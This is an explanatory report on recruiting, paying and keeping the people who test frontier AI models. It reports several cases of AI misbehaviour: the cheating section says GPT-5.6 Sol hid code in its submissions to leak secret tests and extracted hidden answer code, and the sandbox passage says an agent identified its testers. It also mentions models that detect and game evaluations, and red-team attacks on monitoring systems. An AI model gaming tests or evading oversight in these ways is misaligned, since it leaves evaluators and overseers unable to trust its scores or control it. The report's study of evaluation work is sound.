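# Staffing shortages in AI evaluation: recruiting and keeping the people who test frontier models

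## What does testing a frontier model involve, and what skills does it take?

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and evaluators are the people who design, build, run and interpret tests of them.

Some evaluators work for AI companies, testing their employers' own models. Others work for government testing bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The US equivalent, CAISSI, is part of NIST, the national standards institute, and was called CAISI until recently, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Non-profits such as METR, in Berkeley,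 California, and some specialist firms test models from outside the companies. The San Francisco company Scale AI, for example, has built a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a score) to help government agencies judge chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

A capability evaluation measures the best a model can do in a field such as hacking or biology. A safety evaluation checks whether a model behaves as intended and whether its safeguards hold. Safety results are harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. UK AISI has a team working on this problem, and it warned in its advert for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* that safety claims become unreliable if models can detect and game evaluations. Some safety work involves attacking the safeguards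 directly. METR's *Updates* report a three-week exercise from March 2026 in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Much testing happens before a model is released to the public, and this depends on the developer's cooperation. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can learn little about how much a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them.

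### One evaluation from start to finish

METR has described one of its tests, the time-horizon evaluation, in detail. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may well finish a two-hour task in minutes.

Testing a frontier model starts with deciding which harm to test for. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it named two: AI systems automating AI research, and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside human control. Both call for tests of the model's software and research skills. Concerns about pathogens or power grids would require different tests and different experts to write them.

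Part of testing a frontier model is writing the tasks it attempts. A METR task consists of written instructions, some starter files and a program that scores the answer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives a nine-minute example in which the model must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour example, the model must write custom graphics-chip code that makes a trading simulator 30 times faster.

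Such tasks are easy to write badly. When METR (2026) revised its suite of 170 tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed 53. The typical problems were confusing instructions, scoring errors and reward hacking, in which a model collects points without doing the work. Cyber tasks also need specialist authors. UK AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists reconnaissance, credential theft, movement between machines and reverse engineering among the steps. Whoever writes such a test has to know how real intrusions unfold to make that sequence believable.

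**Human baselines.** A model's score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows how hard the tasks are, so evaluators also measure how skilled people perform on the same work. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these baseline attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for success and speed.

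Even so, the human baselines were not fully reliable. The payment scheme gave contractors a reason to abandon hard tasks for easier paid work. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same formula to the humans as to the models, people paid to spend up to eight hours on a task had a horizon of about 1.5 hours, which the researchers considered artificially low. In a separate check, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. Noticing such problems and deciding how to handle them requires training in experimental design. The problems are worse for long tasks because baselines for them take so much skilled time. Of the 31 tasks in the 2026 suite that take a human eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for 5 and estimated the rest.

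**Building the test environment.** Infrastructure and security engineers build and secure the environment for testing the model. This is usually a sandbox, an isolated computer system where the model can run code and use tools without affecting anything real. Some of this software is now shared. METR built its own platform, Vivaria, in 2023 and has since moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI. Sealing a sandbox properly is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the engineers' countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can identify its testers may also be able to tell that it is being tested.

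**Elicitation** is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its step-by-step work. They try it on a small development set of tasks and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Then they score it on a separate, larger test set so that the tuning doesn't inflate the result.

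The set-up can change how well a model scores. On the same tasks, METR estimated a time horizon of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 under Vivaria and 78 minutes under Inspect. The intervals around the two figures overlap widely, but a task-by-task comparison found that o3 and GPT-4o did score higher under Vivaria, while three other models showed no significant difference. The number of tokens (chunks of text) a model can read and write also matters. In the UK AISI data on "The Last Ones", the limit was 100 million. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, so employers want people who have spent a lot of time with language models and can tell whether a failure comes from the model's own limits or a badly configured tool.

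METR launches six independent runs of each task, about 1,000 in all. In theory this takes a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need repair. Results also go out of date quickly. When UK AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed a cyber range called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, and the improvement came without a new model release.

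Part of testing a frontier model is reading transcripts, the records of what the model did in each run. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged ones and settle the scores. Transcripts also help testers understand why a model failed. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by an older GPT-4 model and 32 by o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of its runs, while o1 did so in 2. o1's most common fault was giving up too early, which it did in 16 runs. Reading transcripts takes enough programming knowledge to follow what the model was attempting, and the patience to keep looking after dozens of dull runs.

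**Analysing the scores.** METR turns each run into a pass or a fail and fits this curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, which is why *h* is called the 50% horizon. To get a margin of error, the analysts recompute the result thousands of times on random resamples of task families, tasks and runs. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published measurements.

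The evaluator then has to write a report explaining what the result means for the original threat, for readers who range from engineers to ministers. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk incremental improvement on its predecessors.

Evaluators have to protect confidential information at every step. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model writes. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, because even saying "we don't have access to that model" reveals something. METR also reported that attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models in March 2026 and ran up substantial charges, and that others systematically probed its systems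 in May.

### Why judgement cannot be left out: GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed the process above but produced no usable number. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

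METR then had to decide how to count those attempts, and the answer depended almost entirely on the decision:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

The top estimate, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* described as nearly seven working weeks, is more than twenty times the bottom one. Each way of counting cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it never did. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. No formula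 settles which rule is right, and METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still had to reach a conclusion about risk. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This inference seems reasonable, but weaker than one based on an independent measurement, because some of the evidence came from the company being tested. METR disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

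METR also had to interpret what the cheating implied about safety. It found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. It added that a future model with a much cleaner record could worry it more, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who only counted incidents would judge the model with the cleaner record to be safer.

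### What employers ask for

Job adverts list this mix of skills, although employers combine them differently. In its advert for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR requires strong software engineering, speed and close attention to detail, including the ability to spot bugs in transcripts. It lists research taste, project management, good writing and skill in dealing with outside parties as extras. The duties make these extras less optional, because the same team runs the models, checks and explains the results, improves the software and coordinates with AI companies and regulators.

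CAISSI's job notice for its Frontier Assessment team, issued under the old name CAISI, has a similar gap between entry requirements and duties. At the lower of two grades, applicants need a year of specialised experience and a background in either machine learning or software engineering. Once hired, they may evaluate American and foreign models, run experiments, maintain the test infrastructure, work with other teams on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and brief officials.

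The EU has gone furthest in dividing up the work. The European AI Office's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) set out ten sub-profiles for its Technology Specialist posts, including machine learning, software engineering, security, safety, auditing and risk areas such as cyber or chemical and biological weapons. Candidates need to fit only one, and the office plans to combine them in multidisciplinary teams. UK AISI is somewhere in between, with separate requirements for research scientists, who design the experiments and look for flaws in safety claims, and research engineers, who build the systems, but it welcomes people anywhere on the range from one to the other.

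People with all of these skills are bound to be scarcer than people with only one. If one in ten good software engineers can also run machine-learning experiments, and one in ten of those knows enough about network intrusion to write a realistic attack task, then only ten in a thousand engineers have all three skills. These numbers are invented, and the real drop is probably smaller because skills cluster (a good engineer is more likely than average to pick up machine learning).

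Teams partly solve this problem by hiring specialists who cover for each other. This works less well in a small team, and teams still need someone who understands enough about both sandboxes and models to tell when an odd score comes from a broken sandbox rather than a weak model. Job adverts are good evidence of which skills employers want, but they aren't a reliable guide to how few people have them.

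A degree doesn't identify such people either. CAISSI does not let applicants qualify for its post through education. According to its *Careers* page, METR uses coding screens, take-home tests and interviews, and typically brings candidates in for about two days of trial work.

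## How many people do this work, and is there a shortage?

The number of evaluators depends on who counts as one. Evaluation bodies also employ managers, policy specialists and operations staff, so their total headcount overstates the number of people who can build or run a test. Evaluators at AI companies are harder to count, because the same engineer may test a model's safeguards one month and fix them the next.

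METR's staff are easier to count because it publishes their names by role. In late November 2026, it listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, a total of 32, not counting leadership and policy staff. Press figures for the whole organisation are similar. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described a 30-person non-profit in April 2026, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, relaying a Business Insider interview, gave a figure of around 35 for that summer.

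One project can occupy much of a team this small. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) credits 11 contributors, including eight of METR's 25 listed technical staff, or about a third, although some may have contributed only briefly. A month earlier, Anthropic had brought six METR employees into its offices as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work temporarily inside a company with access to its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). If all six were technical staff, they made up about a quarter of the team.

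Several other organisations do similar work. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, METR's founder Beth Barnes mentioned Apollo Research, another non-profit evaluator, and Pattern Labs, a specialist in cyber testing. METR reported in October 2026 that one of the two people who spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring came from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Smaller national institutes, such as Japan's and Singapore's, should be counted too.

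The three large government teams each need a different correction:

- UK AISI employs its own research scientists and engineers, but it also funds outside evaluators, including METR.
- The American government's testers work inside NIST, whose total headcount is no guide to their number.
- The EU AI Office enforces a law, so many of its staff never run a test, and it pays METR for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks.

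Adding up published headcounts would give a poor total because some bodies count all staff and others only technical staff. A tally by project would count some people twice, since a METR researcher could spend one month at Anthropic and the next advising Brussels. The company teams are the largest uncertainty. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that a big AI company has far more technical talent than METR, but she was describing people who mostly make models more capable. Counting those with "evaluation" in their job title would not show how many could run a good evaluation, or spend part of their week doing so.

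METR, one of the best-known third-party evaluators, has a technical staff in the twenties, according to its own numbers. That makes the occupation small, at least outside AI companies and governments, but it doesn't mean there is a shortage.

### What economists mean by a shortage

Economists use "labour shortage" to mean that employers want to fill more posts, at the pay they offer, than there are qualified people willing to take them. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which an employer is short of staff whenever it would like more. If an employer offers a surgeon a cleaner's wages, the post will stay vacant for a long time, but that doesn't show that the country lacks surgeons.

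American economists argued over this definition in the 1950s, when the public was worried about a lack of scientists and engineers. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Demand and Supply*, treated demand and supply as schedules, which list a quantity for each salary. As the salary rises, employers want fewer engineers, while more people are willing to do the work. On this view, there is no fixed number of engineers that a country "needs".

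A shortage should raise pay, because employers who cannot hire enough people at current salaries will bid against each other. According to the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, Blank and Stigler found that engineers' salaries had instead fallen since 1939 relative to those of doctors, dentists and lawyers, and relative to the wages of manufacturing workers. Over eighty years, the number of chemists and engineers had also grown more than 17 times as much as the American labour force.

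A decline since 1939 could still hide a shortage in the most recent years. In *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked in what sense a shortage could exist. Arrow and Capron (1959) then argued in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* that a shortage can persist even where employers are free to raise pay, as long as demand keeps growing and pay takes time to respond.

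Pay is slow to rise because a manager has to notice that good candidates are turning the job down, persuade someone to approve a higher salary, and perhaps raise the pay of existing staff to match. By the time the employer offers the new salary, it wants still more people. Pay keeps rising, but so does the salary needed to fill every post, because demand keeps growing.

The argument can be written with four quantities. Demand grows by *g* posts a year. Pay rises at a speed of *k* for each unfilled post. For each unit by which pay rises, employers give up *b* posts as too expensive, and *d* more qualified people come forward. A pay rise therefore closes the gap from both sides, and

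change in the shortage per year = *g* − *k*(*b* + *d*) × shortage

When the shortage is small, the first term is larger and the shortage grows. As it grows, more unfilled posts push pay up faster, until the two terms are equal and the shortage stops changing:

lasting shortage = *g* / (*k*(*b* + *d*))

Suppose employers want 60 more evaluators every year. Each $1,000 increase in pay leads employers to cut one post and two more people to seek the work, so *b* + *d* is 3. Pay rises by $500 a year for each unfilled post, so *k* is 0.5 with pay measured in thousands of dollars. The lasting shortage is 60 / (0.5 × 3), or 40 posts. If employers respond half as fast, *k* falls to 0.25 and the shortage doubles to 80.

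These numbers are invented, but varying them one at a time shows why a shortage is hard to diagnose from its size:

| Case | Lasting shortage | Rise in pay each year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 posts | $20,000 |
| Pay responds half as fast | 80 posts | $20,000 |
| Only half a person, on average, comes forward per $1,000 | 80 posts | $40,000 |
| Demand grows twice as fast | 80 posts | $40,000 |

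Slow pay-setting, scarce skills and rapid growth in demand can each leave 80 posts vacant. Pay data only partly distinguish these causes. Salaries rise twice as fast when skills are scarce or demand is growing rapidly, but slow pay-setting does not change the rate, because employers respond half as much to each vacancy and have twice as many vacancies. An analyst who sees only that pay is rising by $20,000 a year cannot tell whether 40 posts are vacant or 80.

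How fast pay responds also affects how quickly a shortage shrinks after a boom. If demand stopped growing, the shortage in the starting case would halve in about five and a half months, or in 11 months if pay responded half as fast.

The simple version treats evaluators as interchangeable, but a cyber specialist can't replace a biologist. It also assumes that the supply of evaluators grows as soon as pay rises. Someone attracted by this year's salaries may need years of training first, so *d* can be close to zero at the start and much larger later. Finally, it counts only posts an employer wants to fill and can pay for. Unfunded work may be just as important to public safety, but it doesn't add to a labour shortage.

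### METR: short of people or short of money?

Barnes has said for more than a year that METR cannot find enough people. She told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that it was "more bottlenecked on talent than on fundraising", and that hiring technical staff had been the limit on its growth. The shortage extended beyond machine learning experts, and she asked why METR could not hire even a senior software engineer or someone to maintain its computing systems. In 2026 she told Business Insider, as Business Standard reported, that METR had raised substantial funds but was still struggling to hire enough researchers.

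METR's finances support her view. In late 2025 it was still appealing for donations, and it estimated that its three main areas of work could each use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). On 14 August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over the previous six months. That would pay 35 people for about four years, even at $503,000 a year, the top of its advertised pay, before taxes, computing and other costs.

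Over roughly the same period, METR grew from about 30 people to about 35. A lack of money probably did not keep it from growing faster, although the timing leaves some doubt. According to Business Standard, METR secured the $71 million only after Barnes had spoken to Business Insider. Donors may have committed the money late in the six months or spread it over several years, and METR needs time to hire people with new funding.

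In the 2025 interview, Barnes said that METR had not yet pushed AI companies hard for better access to their models because it lacked the staff to press the case inside each company. She also did not want to ask a company for something costly and then find that METR could not use it.

By May 2026 the workload had grown. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) quotes Barnes describing METR, other independent bodies and the companies' own safety teams as "woefully under-resourced". She wrote that they were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough and to run all the evaluations that companies and governments requested.

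This is good evidence of too much work, but weaker evidence of a labour shortage. "Under-resourced" can refer to money or computing as well as people, and a company's request for testing doesn't show that METR has a job it can't fill. METR might decline some requests even with twice the staff. Barnes said in 2025 that companies tended to want a promise that METR would test every model on demand, so that they could say someone had tested it. METR preferred to develop better methods, and she hoped other organisations would take on the routine testing.

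**Would higher pay fill the posts?** Barnes accepted in the interview that money and talent can substitute for each other. She said METR already paid roughly as much in cash as AI companies did but, as a non-profit, had no shares to offer. A somewhat higher salary would therefore attract few extra people, but one close to ten times as high might compete with company equity for some candidates.

The entire $71 million would pay for about 14 years of one person's work at ten times METR's top advertised salary. Barnes's distinction between talent and money is therefore reasonable for any pay rise that METR could afford, but it does not hold for sums that would compete with a successful company's shares. In Arrow and Capron's terms, *d* is small over the range of salaries that METR could afford.

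Equity can also make the companies' effective pay rise faster than METR's during a boom, even if both review salaries equally often. When investors value a company more highly, the shares it has promised to its staff become worth more without a manager approving a pay rise. A non-profit like METR has to raise the money and then decide to spend it on salaries.

AI companies employ many of the people METR wants. Barnes thought that too many people chose companies over non-profits and governments, partly because the companies paid more than governments and recruited more aggressively. This is a shortage for METR, but for the field as a whole the problem is partly where people work. If METR hired an engineer from a team that builds more capable models, the field would gain an evaluator. If it hired an experienced tester from a company's own evaluation team, it would leave a vacancy there, although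 the public might still gain from having that person work outside the company.

Claims of a shortage deserve some skepticism, because nearly every employer would like more good applicants at its current salaries. Barnes's account is more persuasive than most because, when she repeated it in 2026, METR had already raised substantial funds and was not trying to hire at low pay. But it describes one unusual employer, with high standards and a small recruiting operation, and other evaluation bodies may have unfilled jobs for different reasons.

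### Many candidates and few hires

METR has also described its recruitment much more positively. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors helped it hire excellent researchers between March and June 2026, some from top PhD programmes. It also gave permanent jobs to some of its strongest infrastructure contractors and hired an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another non-profit. Barnes's statement about being under-resourced dates from the middle of those four months.

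METR wrote the report for its supporters, so it had a reason to emphasize its successes. Even so, the hires suggest that it can find some qualified people. The most likely explanation is that METR attracts plenty of candidates and hires a few very good ones, but wants more people of that quality than it can get.

Employers can receive many applications and still face a shortage, because the same people apply for several posts. In a hypothetical field with 100 evaluation posts and 200 job-seekers who each apply for ten of them, employers receive 2,000 applications, or 20 per post, and reject at least 95% of them, even though there are only two people per post. If only 40 of the 200 can do the work, at least 60 posts stay empty. A low acceptance rate therefore reflects the number of applications per post and gives little indication of how many applicants employers could use. A better measure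 would count each applicant once and record how many passed the technical tests.

A queue like that can be miserable for applicants. A capable graduate may get ten rejections from organisations that publicly complain about a lack of talent, and both the graduate and the organisations can be describing their experience accurately.

The hiring standard is partly the employer's choice. METR's selection process is expensive because tests and trial days take staff time, and METR also pays candidates for that work and covers their travel, subject to visa and other restrictions. It could fill positions sooner if it lowered its standard, but it has good reasons for caution. A weak evaluator may miss a broken scoring program or accept a result that a model obtained by cheating, and a better evaluator has to spend time checking that person's work.

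Strict hiring standards can also exclude people who would have done the job well. Speed in a coding test may not predict whether someone will notice an odd pattern after reading dozens of dull transcripts. To find out, an employer would have to track the candidates it rejected and compare their later work with that of the people it hired. If many of the rejected candidates did good evaluation work elsewhere, the selection process would be creating part of the shortage.

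**Is the scarcity only among senior people?** Most of the jobs Barnes described in 2025 were senior posts in research, software engineering and computing infrastructure, and she said METR was always looking for senior technical people. She also said that some candidates she considered relatively senior, whom METR had hoped would mentor others, joined a company instead because they wanted more experienced mentors themselves.

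A shortage of experienced evaluators is self-reinforcing, because a team with few of them can train fewer beginners and is less attractive to people who want to learn from them. If each experienced evaluator can supervise two newcomers, a body with ten of them can take on 20, whether 50 people apply or 5,000. The same lack of experienced people can therefore leave senior posts vacant and junior applicants without places. More junior applicants would not ease the shortage, at least until some of those already hired had learned enough to supervise others.

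But METR also sought individual researchers, not just leaders, in an early 2026 advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. They would work on capabilities and on how well humans can monitor AI systems. Only the alignment team, which studies whether models behave as intended, wanted to hire a leader before researchers. METR also told applicants that they might not have every skill on its list. Together with the hires from PhD programmes, this suggests that METR will take people early in their careers if they are good enough.

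Barnes drew a similar distinction when she described some of METR's staff as young in age but senior in ability. The shortage does seem to be mainly of people who are senior in ability, meaning they can turn a vague question about a model into a sound test without much supervision. Few people have had time to gain long experience of the job, so that can hardly be the requirement. METR itself became independent only in December 2023.

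## What do evaluators earn, and why do they change jobs?

Advertised salaries for technical staff who test frontier models or build the safeguards around them range from about $55,000 a year at the EU AI Office to $850,000 at Anthropic. The gap in total pay is wider, because AI companies usually also give their staff shares, which advertised salaries don't include.

### What the adverts offer

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies what advanced models can do and builds defences against them. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* both list an annual salary of $320,000 to $850,000, a range that covers several levels of seniority.

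The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is the Preparedness team, which measures dangerous capabilities and works on safeguards. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) lists a base salary of $310,000 to $460,000. *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* lists $380,000 to $500,000, but that job mainly involves designing protections against cyber misuse, and testing is one part of it. Other specialists on the team earn similar amounts, with $347,000 to $400,000 listed in *Data Scientist, Preparedness* and $325,000 in *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*. OpenAI offers shares on top of all these salaries.

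Google DeepMind's figures look much lower. It advertises $174,000 to $253,000, plus shares and a target bonus of 15%, in *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind*. The salary range is almost the same in *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind*, a job that includes writing evaluations for cyber, chemical and biological risks. Google notes in the second listing that its American listings show only base salary, so these ranges may leave out a large part of what a DeepMind evaluator earns.

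METR, which has no shares to give, offered $286,000 to $503,000 for its evaluation role in August 2026. Earlier that year it offered $250,000 to $450,000 for a research role, with "much higher" pay possible for exceptional researchers. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* offers up to $578,583 to investigators who spend weeks inside AI companies after a security incident. OpenAI offered a lower salary, $555,000, for the head of its whole Preparedness team, but included shares, as reported in Business Today's *$5,55,000 plus equity* (2025).

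Governments pay far less. Most offers at UK AISI total between £65,000 and £145,000, which combines a civil-service salary with a "technical allowance". At the top level, the allowance (£73,475) is larger than the salary (£71,525). Few applicants are likely to be offered the top figure. UK AISI planned to fill a research post on its Model Transparency team in mid-2026 at £85,000 to £95,000, or possibly £105,000 to £115,000 for an exceptional candidate.

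The General Schedule, the main American federal pay scale, topped out at $195,200 in 2025, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Agencies can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with permission from the government's personnel office, but total pay may not exceed $250,600. Someone at the top of the scale can therefore receive at most $55,400 in bonuses, about 28% of salary, even with permission for 50%. The personnel office can lift the cap on total pay for posts it designates as critical. NIST has its own pay bands, so these ceilings are only a guide to what its AI testing centre can offer.

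Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office's recent postings offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000.

| Employer and role | Advertised salary | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | $320,000–$850,000 | benefits and any shares |
| OpenAI, frontier cyber risks | $380,000–$500,000 | shares and bonus |
| OpenAI, Preparedness researcher | $310,000–$460,000 | shares and bonus |
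| Google DeepMind, risk assessment | $174,000–$253,000 | shares and 15% target bonus |
| METR, incident investigation | $402,048–$578,583 | benefits |
| METR, evaluation | $286,000–$503,000 | benefits |
| UK AISI, all technical levels | £65,000–£145,000 (about $88,000–$196,000) | employer pension payment of 28.97% of base salary |
| US General Schedule ceiling, from Salvador and colleagues | $195,200 | bonuses, up to $250,600 in total |
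| EU AI Office, from Transformer | $55,000–$120,000 | low tax |

The conversion uses $1.35 to the pound. None of the ranges is total compensation, and only the federal limit of $250,600 includes bonuses.

In August 2026 the Chinese financial site 金融界 published *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an account of Business Insider's interview with METR's Beth Barnes. The first half of the headline means roughly "can't hire people even at $500,000 a year". OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise salaries of $500,000 before shares. Their adverts support METR's description of its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies. They also suggest that difficulty hiring at $500,000 doesn't show that money can't solve the problem.

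**Pay has risen.** In May 2024, METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. The range for its 2026 evaluation role started 59% higher and ended 20% higher. OpenAI's spring 2025 listing for *Research Engineer, Preparedness* offered $200,000 to $370,000. The range for the researcher post it advertised nine months later started 55% higher and ended 24% higher.

The rise in pay is weak evidence of a shortage of evaluators. Arrow and Capron's account of shortages predicts such a rise, but the job titles and duties also changed, and pay would also have risen if companies were competing to hire machine-learning engineers of every kind. The bottom of each range rose faster than the top, which might mean that employers had stopped recruiting at the most junior levels.

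### One comparison after tax

Suppose an engineer has three offers. The EU AI Office will pay $120,000, the top of its range. UK AISI will pay £90,000, the middle of the pay range for the level at which it expected to fill the Model Transparency post. OpenAI will pay $310,000, the bottom of its range for a Preparedness researcher. This example assumes a rate of 15% for the special low tax that EU staff pay and 40% for American taxes in San Francisco. Income tax and National Insurance on £90,000 come to about £27,200. The example leaves out staff pension contributions.

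| Offer | Salary | Deductions | Take-home pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $120,000 | 15% (assumed) | $102,000 |
| UK AISI | $121,500 | 30% | about $84,700 |
| OpenAI | $310,000 | 40% (assumed) | $186,000 |

Before tax, the British and EU offers are almost equal, but after tax the engineer keeps about a fifth more in Brussels. The EU offer pays more after tax as long as its deductions are below about 29%. UK AISI's pension contribution adds about £12,800 a year to the British offer, but the engineer can't spend that money until retirement.

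Tax also shrinks OpenAI's lead over the EU, from 2.6 times the salary to 1.8 times the take-home pay, but shares more than restore it. Transformer reported that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. If OpenAI's offer were worth $1 million in total, $690,000 of it would be shares and bonuses, more than twice the salary. If those were taxed at 50%, the engineer would gain $531,000 a year after tax, or 5.2 times the EU figure.

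Few evaluators at the bottom of OpenAI's pay range are likely to receive a million-dollar package, and the shares in such a package could lose value before anyone can sell them. Salvador and colleagues report that a median software engineer at AI companies receives over $500,000, which is closer to the middle of the market. They took the figure from Levels.fyi, a website where workers report their pay, and such totals normally include shares. It is still twice the most a federal employee can usually receive.

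### Why evaluators stay or leave

Neither METR's staff page nor the job adverts of UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic give a turnover rate or an average length of service. Transformer reported that at least two members of the EU AI Office moved to UK AISI during 2025. Two departures would be under 2% of the office's more than 125 staff, but this counts only people who went to UK AISI and announced it on LinkedIn. If both were among the 27 technology specialists the Commission had recruited for the office, they made up about 7% of that group.

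Even a published turnover rate would be hard to interpret for a small team. METR has 25 technical staff, so a single resignation would mean losing 4% of them. The evidence on why people stay or leave therefore comes mostly from job conditions and accounts by people who have changed jobs.

Fixed terms create turnover by design. The US Tech Force, a programme that places technical fellows in federal agencies, uses terms of one to two years. Salvador and colleagues report that the programme plans teams of about 30 to 40 people at most large agencies. If every fellow leaves after two years, an agency has to replace 15 to 20 of them each year to keep its team the same size. The EU AI Office also hires its technology specialists on fixed-term contracts. Permanent leaders do not necessarily stay longer. The American testing centre has lost directors to both dismissal and resignation.

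**Promotion** is a particular problem in government. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI now at the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety non-profit, says that rigid promotion structures in the British public sector can frustrate staff. Limits on pay may be one reason. UK AISI's pay bands from Level 3 to Level 6 are each £10,000 wide, with a £10,000 gap between one band and the next. A researcher who starts at the bottom of Level 4, on £85,000, can get a raise of at most £10,000 without a promotion, however much a company would pay for their added experience.

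Security clearance can limit what people can do after they join. UK AISI requires a criminal record check and basic clearance before anyone starts, strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorism check, and asks for more in some roles. It can hire people of any nationality, but Wallich told GovInsider that experts who haven't lived in Britain for long may be unable to share their knowledge in classified settings. A foreign specialist on nerve agents or network intrusion could therefore be hired but kept out of the meetings where their expertise is most needed.

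Researchers build their reputations on public work, but much evaluation work is confidential. METR's secrecy levels cover its relationships with AI companies, its policy work and its funding as well as unreleased models. Apollo Research starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to relax it must justify the change, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). This secrecy can hurt an evaluator's next job application. UK AISI, for example, asks applicants for a track record of relevant work, "whether technical publications, blog posts, or other publicly visible contributions", and someone who has spent two years on secret tests may have little to show. UK AISI does promise its own staff opportunities to publish.

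**Access to models and computing power** can be better at a testing body than at a company. Staff at an AI company see their employer's unreleased models in great detail, but rarely a competitor's. UK AISI offers its researchers pre-release access to models from several companies, and they can compare records of how different companies' models reason. It also promises ample computing power and freedom from commercial pressure. Someone who wants to know whether a safety problem affects one model or all of them has a good reason to accept a lower salary there. The advantage depends on the companies continuing to grant access.

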